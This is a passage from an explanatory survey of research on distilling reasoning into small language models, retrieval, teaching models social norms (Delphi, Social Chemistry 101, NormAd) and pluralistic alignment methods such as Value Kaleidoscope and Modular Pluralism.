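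A stronger teacher made no difference on either test. The method in the last row sorted the questions by difficulty, then had the smaller teacher explain the easier half and the larger teacher explain the harder half. This added a few points, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of either the questions or the teachers. The best student still got 56 per cent on StrategyQA, while its teachers got 66 and 70.

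### The dispute over a capacity gap

One explanation for such results is a *capacity gap*, meaning that a small student can't learn well from a teacher that is too far ahead of it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 problems, comparing long solutions with short ones, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. These are the average scores of some of the students on five mathematics tests.

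| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, while larger ones did better with long solutions. The evidence against large teachers is weaker, because the 3-billion-parameter student did about equally well with a large or a small teacher. Training that student on a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short ones raised its average score to 45.9.

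Training most changed the probabilities that the students gave to words like "wait" and "but", which mark a style of reasoning but carry little of its content. A small student may therefore pick up a teacher's style before it learns the teacher's method. Students that specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than general ones of the same size, so the researchers suspected that small models fall behind partly because they know too little about the subject. If the same holds for everyday life, a small model may need to learn the facts before it can learn to reason with them.

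In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated part of the experiment and added the students' scores from before training. In most cases, training had made the students worse, so the original comparison largely showed which kind of teaching harmed them less. It had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one advantage of a strong teacher, its ability to supply correct solutions to more problems.

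Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks, such as working out dates, on which the teachers were far better than the students, and trained the students on all of each teacher's correct answers. Training now usually helped. Signs of a capacity gap appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks where training worked when they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared long reasoning with short. Wherever the two teachers' abilities differed greatly, students did at least as well with the stronger one, mainly because it supplied more training examples.

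They reasonably conclude that the gap doesn't consistently dominate, although it often does, in 8 out of 11 cases. Most of the results come from single training runs and about 100 test questions per task, so the result for any one task is weak evidence. The two studies have conflicting results on the length of the reasoning, perhaps because one used mathematics and the other a mixture of puzzles.

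VibeThinker-3B suggests that any gap at 3 billion parameters isn't a fixed limit. Its base model belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family as the 3-billion-parameter student in the table, and both models learned from long solutions. The student scored 3.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, while VibeThinker-3B scored 91.4 per cent on the 2025 edition. The difference comes mostly from Xu and colleagues' more extensive training, which used a wider range of problems and a great deal of reinforcement learning. That training depended on checking answers automatically, which is seldom possible with everyday advice.

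### Looking facts up

A small model doesn't have to store everything it needs. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program divides a collection of documents into short passages and turns each into an embedding. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar, and adds them to the prompt. A common measure of similarity between a question q and a passage d is

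cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Chan, Nanni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models*, combined this with distilled reasoning. They took web pages about medical conditions from Britain's National Health Service, had larger models write patients' questions and reasoning about them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the results. They report large gains in accuracy, approaching that of leading models, and an organisation can run the system without sending private data elsewhere. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, so not all of their models fit on a laptop.

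Medical questions suit retrieval because the pages state the facts and patients usually mention symptoms that the search can match. Everyday requests often have neither advantage. Few web pages say that a car has to be at the car wash, so someone would have to supply a collection of such statements, like ATOMIC. The collection would be easy to store, since 0.65 billion bits is only about 81 megabytes.

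Finding the right statement is harder. Chan and colleagues distinguish systems that reason first and then decide whether to search from systems that always search before reasoning. A model that decides whether to search has to detect that it is missing information. If it treats the car wash question as one about a short walk, it has no reason to look up what a car wash requires. It may instead search for, and find, plenty of advice on walking 50 metres.

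Searching every time avoids that problem, and a search for "car wash" might well find the right statement. But it would also find others, about prices, opening hours, water and wax, and the model would still have to pick out the one that matters. Bar-Hillel made the same objection about a list of axioms. In Jo's experiment, too, background facts alone helped only a little.

Supplying exactly the right fact works much better. On the paired questions, nearly every answer was right once a clause stated the hidden constraint. But the smallest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and a model a tenth of that size might do worse. The clause also appeared only where it was relevant, which a search can't guarantee. If someone were going to the car wash to buy a gift card, a search could still return the fact that a car must be there to be washed, and the model would have to recognise that it doesn't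 matter.

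## Can a model learn social norms from people's judgements?

Talking loudly in a library is rude. It's fine if the library has closed down for good, and it's the right thing to do if the building is on fire, but it's wrong if the speaker is lying about the fire. Each detail changes the judgement, and nobody could list every such detail in advance.

Social norms have many exceptions, as rules about birds do, but they also depend on people's opinions in a way that facts about birds don't. An act is rude largely because enough people in a community regard it as rude. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes appropriateness as something people construct together, which depends on context and changes over time. People follow norms with little thought, much as they follow habits, so they seldom need to state them. Norms also differ between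 communities. For example, a guest who finishes everything on the plate is polite in one country and slightly rude in another.

Since norms depend on what people think, an obvious way to teach them to a model is to collect people's judgements.

### Rules of thumb from crowd workers

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) started with 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 60 per cent came from two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The rest came from an advice column and a collection of short everyday stories.

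Paid workers read each situation and wrote one to five *rules of thumb*, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable behaviour. Each rule paired a judgement with an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Rules had to make sense on their own and apply to more than one case, so a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother would have been too specific.

For the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include:

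- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The first and last rules apply to the person telling the story, and the other two apply to the friend. All four rules are reasonable, but they don't settle how bad the punch was or whether the theft excuses it at all.

The workers wrote 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them distinct. They also labelled the rules and actions, for example by legality, by how much social pressure people feel, and by how many people they guessed would agree. Forbes and colleagues limited the project to the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America.

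### Training Delphi

Choi's group then used these rules to train Delphi, a model that judges everyday acts. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million moral judgements (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). Nearly nine in ten come from Social Chemistry 101. The others come from collections of clear-cut moral cases, short stories that each include a moral and an immoral action, and offensive social media posts.

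A program turned each rule into several training examples. It used the action as a question ("running the blender at 5am") and the judgement as the answer ("it's rude"), sometimes adding the original situation. It also reversed some rules, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", to which the model should answer "no, it is kind". The program made about 1.45 million examples from 292,000 rules, or five per rule, so the bank's size overstates how many separate judgements people made.

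Delphi has 11 billion parameters, which makes it slightly too large to count as a small model. The researchers fine-tuned Google's T5 first on common-sense tests and then on the Norm Bank. They included the common-sense stage because moral judgements often depend on ordinary facts. For example, whether someone may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin depends on what would happen if the child did it. For each act, Delphi outputs a label (good, neutral or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's dangerous".

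The researchers tested Delphi on examples from the Norm Bank that they had kept out of its training.

| Model | Help with this task | Agreed with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | solved examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | none | 79.5% |
| Delphi | trained on the Norm Bank | 92.8% |

Like COMET, Delphi had the advantage of training on this kind of question. GPT-4 was given no solved examples, though such examples had raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points. Delphi's true lead over GPT-4 is therefore probably smaller than 13 points.

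Delphi also needed surprisingly few training examples. With 0.1 per cent of them, or about 1,400, it scored 86.9 per cent. With all of them, it scored 93.2 per cent on the full test set. Most of its ability must therefore have come from earlier training, as Hwang and colleagues had suspected of COMET. Size also helped, since a version built on the smaller T5-large, with about 0.8 billion parameters, did worse.

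The kind of training example mattered more than the number. A model trained on a mix of plain acts ("speaking") and detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") reached 89.7 per cent accuracy, while one trained on seven times as many examples, all of them plain acts, reached 87.1 per cent.

The researchers wrote 259 new situations to test how Delphi handled added details. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Whenever a detail made people's judgement of an act better or worse, Delphi's judgement moved in the same direction. It also matched the size of the change in 74.5 per cent of cases.

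### Where Delphi goes wrong

Delphi's answers can also change when they shouldn't. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi rated practising the drums as okay at noon and at 12:15, but rude at 12:30. Delphi rated torturing a cat in secret as "cruel", but doing so "if others don't see it" as okay. It also rated genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs", apparently because creating jobs usually appears in descriptions of good acts.

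After the group put Delphi online in October 2021, the public soon found more examples. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives one in which Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to form statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of these statements overall, but about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the wording was changed from "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2 per cent. Some of the original rejections may therefore have reflected the fact that poor and homeless people often can't exercise their rights.

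Delphi's answers about other cultures vary in accuracy. It classed a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Most of the people whose judgements it learned from were educated white Americans.

To reduce such errors, the researchers built a second system that checks Delphi's verdicts against each other and against ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It splits an event into parts, so that "shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges the whole event, paraphrases of it and the parts. COMET infers what the event involves, such as a death, so that the system can tell which rules apply. The system then decides which verdicts to keep by maximising

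Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it. For each pair of contradictory verdicts, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of them. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases, and 1 for all others.

Suppose Delphi says an event is okay, but four verdicts from the parts and the rules say it is bad. Keeping Delphi's verdict and dropping the other four gives a score of 3 + 4 = 7. Dropping Delphi's verdict and keeping the other four gives a score of 4 + 4 = 8, so the system drops Delphi's verdict. A majority vote among the remaining verdicts then gives the answer "bad".

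This raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent on difficult questions from the public website and lowered it by 2 per cent on the Norm Bank. The gain is modest, and someone has to choose the rules. The researchers say they used Gert's rules only to show that the method works, and that other sets would also work.

### Does an average have moral authority?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the whole idea of learning norms from people's judgements. They argue that an average of moral judgements only shows what most of the group thinks, because moral questions have no answer that someone can check. An ox's weight can be checked, and at a country fair described by the statistician Francis Galton in 1907, the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the true figure.

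Majority opinion can be wrong. In parts of Europe most people are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on typical judgements there could learn that prejudice. Many Americans once accepted slavery. Views like these change because some people argue against the majority. Talat and colleagues call it "populism without democracy" when a model only repeats what the majority already thought and nobody can argue with it.

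They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes people's views. Calling an act wrong means saying that people shouldn't do it, whatever the speaker's purpose. It's also unclear who would be responsible for a bad verdict. The crowd workers judged single sentences and had no control over how a model would later use their judgements.

Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their 2021 paper. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They say they don't make the further argument needed to get from "most people think this is wrong" to "this is wrong", and that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority.

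Delphi's developers agree that majorities can be prejudiced, and they base their remedy on the philosopher John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*. People start from their ordinary judgements, look for principles that fit them, and then revise both until the judgements and principles are consistent. On this view, Delphi supplies only the ordinary judgements, and principles such as equal rights have to correct them.

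The Norm Bank resembles a survey more than Delphi does. A survey reports who was asked, when, and what percentage gave each answer, whereas Delphi outputs only a judgement such as "it's rude", even for acts that nobody was asked about. Its creators also used it to choose the most morally acceptable sentences for computer-written stories. The crowd's judgement then determines what gets written, whether or not anyone intended it as guidance.

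Still, the objection is much stronger for some norms than for others. Slavery would be wrong even if most people approved of it, but whether it's rude to phone someone at midnight depends mostly on what people in that community mind. Averaging judgements about etiquette is therefore much more like averaging guesses of the ox's weight. The Norm Bank mixes the two kinds of question, following psychologists who see no clear boundary between them. It also contains health advice, such as that drinking soy milk is bad for someone with a soy allergy.

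Talat and colleagues would prefer machines with safety features to machines that make moral judgements, and point out that a seat belt protects people without any grasp of ethics. Unlike a seat belt, though, a model that helps people write messages has to rely on some view of what is appropriate, such as whether a joke suits a funeral speech.

### Predicting the average rating

By 2025, general-purpose models could predict many everyday norms without special training. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus, to make 555 scenarios. The participants, also 555 in number and all from the United States, each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

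The researchers asked four models to estimate the average American rating for every scenario. They then calculated how far each model and each person was from the actual averages:

average error = (1/n) × Σ |ratingᵢ − averageᵢ|

where n is the number of scenarios. People could give only whole numbers, so the table shows the models' results after rounding.

| Model | Average error | Share of people it beat |
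|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

Without rounding, GPT-4.5 beat all 555 people. The newer GPT-5 was better at ranking scenarios from least to most appropriate, but its estimates were further from the actual averages.

The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of a group rates a behaviour 3 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error, even though nobody in the group holds that view. Each person is off by 2 without having misunderstood the norm.

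Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard, not stating a personal taste. That is partly true, but they agree that a future study should ask people to predict the average too. The commonsensicality study did ask people to predict the majority view, and its best model beat only 64.5 per cent of them. The two studies used different statements, scoring and models, so the gap between their results could have several causes.

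The models also tended to make the same mistakes. These are some of the scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, with each model's estimate minus the people's average.

| Scenario | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | −3.7 | +1.6 | −4.1 | −1.5 |
| Reading in class | −2.6 | −0.2 | −5.7 | −4.9 |
| Mumbling at the movies | −2.7 | −2.1 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
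| Kissing at the movies | +2.8 | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.5 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | −4.7 | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Across all 555 scenarios, any two models' errors had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.60. Errors in the survey could explain some of this correlation, because the researchers compared every model with the same survey averages. But the typical uncertainty in those averages was only about 0.3 points, too small to explain much of it.

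The researchers suggest that people took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture, while three of the models apparently interpreted it as reading a novel. The researchers also suspect that films and books contain more kissing in cinemas than real audiences like. These explanations are guesses, but they are plausible and fit the idea that text leaves out what everyone in a place already knows. Because the models share errors, asking a second model is a poor way to check the first.

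### Norms in 75 countries

All of these people were American. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models' knowledge of etiquette from 75 countries with 2,633 short stories. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to say whether this is acceptable. It isn't if the story takes place in Egypt, where guests should leave a little food to show that there was plenty.

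The stories don't name the country. With each story, the researchers gave the model the country alone, the country and a general value (here, appreciation of the host's effort), or the rule itself. The possible answers were yes, no and neutral, so guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

| What the model was told | Three best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 51–56% | not tested |
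| The country and a general value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| The rule | 71–88% | 95.6% |

The models did much better when they had the rule, just as they did on the car wash and similar questions when a clause stated the hidden constraint. But even with the rule, they made more mistakes than people.

Some of those mistakes may come from the test. In a story set in Mexico, Alex offers part of his lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The official answer is "neutral", because the rule supplied with the story is about complimenting food. Many people would call the offer acceptable. The five best models averaged 42 per cent on neutral stories even when given the rule, although the two graduate students who took this part of the test got 98 per cent. The figure of 91.6 per cent also comes from a small test, in which students from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about each country.

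Larger models did better when they were given the rule. Meta's Llama 2 improved as it grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. But on norms too, a well-trained small model could beat a much larger one. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral scored 81.8 per cent, ten points more than the largest Llama 2, and was also among the best when it was told only the country.

The gains from size and better training were largest for stories from English-speaking and European countries, and smaller for those from African and Islamic ones. The average score can therefore rise while the gap between cultures widens. These models date from around 2023, and current ones would probably score higher, but Global PIQA found large gaps between languages in models from 2026.

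NormAd also treats each country as having one set of manners. It takes its rules from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that describes the dominant customs of each country. A model could judge every story correctly and still misjudge a family whose customs differ from the dominant ones.

### From averages to new cases

These studies show that models can predict a surveyed group's average judgement of familiar acts, at least for Americans. People have long written about acts such as reading in church and kissing at the movies, and a model can estimate the usual reaction from those descriptions. Judging a new case well is a different skill, because there may be no usual reaction yet, or the right judgement may depend on a detail that seldom appears in text.

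An AI system's own conduct is one such case. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split money with another, who has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated possible splits, made either by a human or by a language model acting on a human's behalf. They considered the same split most appropriate for both, but overall they rated the model's choices as less appropriate. A model that had learned norms only from judgements about people could predict the most appropriate split and still underestimate how much people would object to other splits made by an AI.

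Pairs of questions that differ by only a few words, which Li and colleagues used to test hidden constraints, would also be useful for testing norms. The change should reverse the judgement in some pairs, as when the library is on fire, and make no difference in others, as when drum practice moves from 12:15 to 12:30. The 259 situations written for Delphi mostly test whether a model responds to details that matter. The drum example suggests that ignoring irrelevant details is at least as hard, and a model can do badly at that while predicting average ratings very well.

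## Whose values should a model follow?

A model that predicts average ratings well still needs a way to answer when people disagree. Developers usually train models as if each question had one correct, or "gold", answer, and Choi's group similarly trained Delphi to give one verdict on each act. Choi told Stanford HAI that working with philosophers such as John Tasioulas of Oxford on machines' moral decisions led her to study questions with several good answers.

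She doesn't think models should be neutral about everything, either. On The TWIML AI Podcast, she said that complete neutrality may be impossible, and that a religious person, for example, may want a model to respect the norms they live by. People who know they have different values can politely agree to disagree, and she wants models to be able to do this too.

### One question, three kinds of answer

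*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, including Choi, 2024) defines three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. Suppose someone asks whether it's all right to lie to protect a friend's feelings.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. When asked about lying to a friend, the model might reply that many people consider a small lie kind, that others think friends owe each other the truth, and that for some it depends on how badly the friend needs to know.

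A *steerable* model answers from a perspective that the user chooses. If the user asks whether lying is ever acceptable and requests the view of Immanuel Kant, the philosopher who held that it is always wrong, the model answers no. It would probably answer yes for a user who puts kindness first.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70 per cent of that population would answer yes, the model answers yes in about 70 of every 100 conversations.

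One model can't always do all of this. Covering every reasonable view in one reply is different from giving one view per reply, with each view appearing as often as it does in the population. Matching a population is useful for testing a survey before paying people to answer it, but a company wouldn't want its customer support answers to vary at random.

Choi also suggests matching human decisions when a model has to pick one option, as in screening job applications. Screening seems a poor use for this approach, because two equally qualified applicants could get different results by chance, and the model would copy the prejudices of human recruiters. Choi accepts that human decisions aren't always fair, and says the aim is at least not to do worse.

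### How preference training affects disagreement

Pre-training pushes a model towards the mix of opinions in its training text. If 70 per cent of writers say yes and the rest say no, the model's average error is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

where p is the probability it gives to "yes". The error is lowest when p is 0.7.

Learning from human preferences, by contrast, can lead a model to give only the majority's answer. If 70 per cent of raters prefer "yes", the fitted score for "yes" is higher than the score for "no" by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. A model trained only to get the highest score would then say yes every time. Developers usually weaken this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model.

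To find out whether real models behave this way, Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after such training. They used multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and from a personality test. They measured how far each model's answers were from people's with the *Jensen-Shannon distance*,

d(P, Q) = √(½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)),

where P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's, and M is the average of the two. It is 0 when they match. With base-2 logarithms and a 70–30 split among people, a model that says yes 60 per cent of the time is 0.09 away, and one that always says yes is 0.41 away.

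| Model | US opinions, before | US opinions, after | Personality, before | Personality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In seven of these eight comparisons, the model with later training was further from people than the pre-trained model. The exception is GPT-3 on personality, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the two GPT-3 models were earlier and later versions of the same model. The pre-trained models weren't close to people either, so leaving out the later training wouldn't be enough to make a model representative.

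### When everyone gets the same answer

Sometimes a system has to apply one rule to everyone, such as a rule about which posts an online forum removes. For such cases, Sorensen and colleagues suggest choosing a *jury* of people, estimating how each of them would rate each option, and combining the ratings with an explicit formula:

w = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

Here uᵢ is one juror's rating, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how much the lowest ratings count.

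Suppose three jurors rate rule A at 9, 9 and 1, and rule B at 6, 6 and 6. With α = 0, the formula is the ordinary average, and A wins 6.3 to 6. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and B wins 6 to 4.3. When α is very large, only the lowest rating matters.

Someone still has to choose α and the jury, but other people can see and dispute those choices. Ordinary preference training also combines people's judgements, but without making explicit whose judgements count or how much. The formula assumes a 9 from one juror means the same as a 9 from another, which may not be true.

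### A small model that lists values

Another approach is to have a model set out what is at stake and leave the decision to the user. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) started with 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi's public website. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties relevant to each situation, 218,000 in all. It explained each entry and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on the context. If the action is lying to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes it and the friend's well-being supports it.

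Three people checked each item in a sample of a tenth of the data, and all three approved 91 per cent of the values, rights and duties.

The researchers then trained a model called Kaleido on this material, using versions of Google's Flan-T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This is symbolic knowledge distillation again, with values instead of everyday inferences. For each new situation, Kaleido generates 100 candidates, scores how relevant each one is, and removes weak ones and near-duplicates. People compared the resulting lists with GPT-4's on 200 situations.

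| Model | List preferred to GPT-4's | Good explanations | Correct on support or opposition | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido, 60 million | 32.0% | 75.9% | 72.3% | 8.5 |
| Kaleido, 220 million | 44.9% | 86.9% | 86.3% | 8.1 |
| Kaleido, 770 million | 57.9% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 8.2 |
| Kaleido, 3 billion | 55.5% | 92.6% | 92.0% | 8.2 |
| Kaleido, 11 billion | 58.3% | 94.8% | 92.6% | 8.3 |
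| GPT-4 | | 94.7% | 93.1% | 7.0 |

A model with 770 million parameters, small enough for a phone, produced lists that people slightly preferred to its teacher's. They may have preferred them partly because they were longer. When the researchers set the 3-billion-parameter version to give about 5 items instead of 8, its score fell from 55.5 to 39 per cent. But length isn't the only factor, because when two versions each gave 11 items, the one without the relevance filter did worse.

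The system can also turn a list into a verdict by adding up

V = Σ (relevance × direction),

where direction is positive for support and negative for opposition. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a direction of −0.8, while the friend's well-being has 0.9 and +0.7. The total is −0.72 + 0.63 = −0.09, which is close to a tie. A user who doesn't want honesty to count can set its weight to zero and get +0.63. This makes it much easier to see where a verdict comes from than with Delphi, but the verdicts agree less well with crowd workers. On the largest part of Delphi's test data, accuracy was 48 per cent, or 63 after an adjustment to fit that data, compared with Delphi's 78.

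Some of its lists contain obvious mistakes. For example, it lists law-abiding behaviour as a reason against driving at the maximum speed of the road, although driving at the speed limit is legal.

### Values learned from another model

Kaleido learned from GPT-4 which values are relevant, so it may have inherited GPT-4's blind spots. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their data may favour the values of majority groups. When they checked for gaps, crowd workers rarely suggested a missing item, and the data included nearly all of the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In a separate study, 613 people from varied backgrounds judged a sample, and they found no significant differences between groups.

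These checks are reassuring about errors but less so about omissions. It's much easier to approve a list than to think of what it leaves out, and all 613 people in the study lived in the United States. Kaleido's relevance scores also had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the share of people who considered a value relevant. Kaleido was trained to predict whether GPT-4 would mention a value, which isn't the same as whether people would consider it relevant.

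A model trained to find reasons on both sides could also create false balance by inventing a defence of something no reasonable person would defend. The researchers wrote ten clearly bad actions and ten clearly good ones to test for this, and Kaleido offered no support for the bad ones and no objection to the good ones. However, twenty examples are too few to rule out the problem.

### Small models for particular communities

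A developer can also add viewpoints from outside the main model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system in which a large model consults several smaller *community models*. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and social media. Each copy comments on the user's question, and how the system uses these comments depends on the kind of pluralism the user needs.

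For an Overton-pluralistic answer, the large model summarises all the comments. For a steered answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its reply on that one. To match a population, it reads one comment at a time and works out a probability for each possible answer. The system then averages the results, giving each community a weight such as its share of the population:

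d = Σ wᵢdᵢ.

Suppose three communities make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a country, and the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 after reading their comments. The combined probability, weighted by population share, is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.71.

The table shows how ChatGPT did on its own, with an instruction to reflect diverse values, and with the community models.

| Test | Alone | With the instruction | With community models |
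|---|---|---|---|
| Judging actions by a given value (accuracy) | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Predicting a US group's most common survey answer | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Distance from survey answers in different countries (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

Much of the large improvement on the last test made up for a loss caused by preference training, since a version of the model without that training already scored 0.360 on its own. With community models, that version scored 0.274.

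For Overton pluralism, the researchers checked how many of the values on Value Kaleidoscope's lists, which came from GPT-4, appeared in an answer. ChatGPT with community models covered 29 per cent, about one and a half times as much as the best alternative. It still missed most of the values, partly because the final answers reflected, on average, only about half of the community models' comments.

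This design lets someone add a model for another community without retraining the large model, even if a company keeps the large model private. The system's match with national surveys improved least for Nigeria, which isn't surprising because the six community models had learned mostly from American and other Western sources. Adding one model trained on descriptions of African cultures brought the system 6.7 per cent closer to survey answers from Nigeria and Kenya, without making it worse for other places.

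A single model for a whole continent also shows how community models can stereotype people. Nigerians and Kenyans disagree with each other and among themselves, but such a model can reduce their differing views to one supposedly typical view. The survey test in the table doesn't penalise this, because it only checks whether a model gives a group's most common answer. A model could get full marks by treating every Democrat or every Catholic as identical. Comparing the whole distribution of answers is a better test. Modelling smaller communities would also help, although it's hard to collect enough text from each.

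Six extra models also make each answer take more compute. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training one small model to give several perspectives, which removes the need for community models and for a larger model to summarise their outputs.

### How alike are different models?

Consulting several models adds little if they all give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as one for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models and measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.

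When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several identical phrases to advertise phone cases.

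It is hard to tell from these numbers how serious the problem is. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and often a style, so they will be more alike however original they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The answers are therefore more alike than a shared request alone would explain, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

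The metaphors illustrate both the problem and the exaggeration. Jiang and colleagues describe two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label answers that Jiang's group had collected from 43 models, and found that 90 per cent of the answers mentioned a river and only 3 per cent mentioned weaving. The rest used many different images. That is striking agreement, but answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer's group tried themselves.

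Neither group has a comparison with people, and people have described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Telling models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the obvious metaphor, reduced the most common idea's share from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

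The part of the Hivemind study most relevant to pluralism is a set of ratings in which 25 people judged each answer or pair of answers. The researchers compared these ratings with scores from reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. The match was worse for answers that people liked about equally and for answers that divided them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such scores handle disagreement badly. That may be right, but some of the drop would happen even with a good judge, because it is hard to rank answers in the same order as people do when their average ratings are nearly the same.

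### Training for variety

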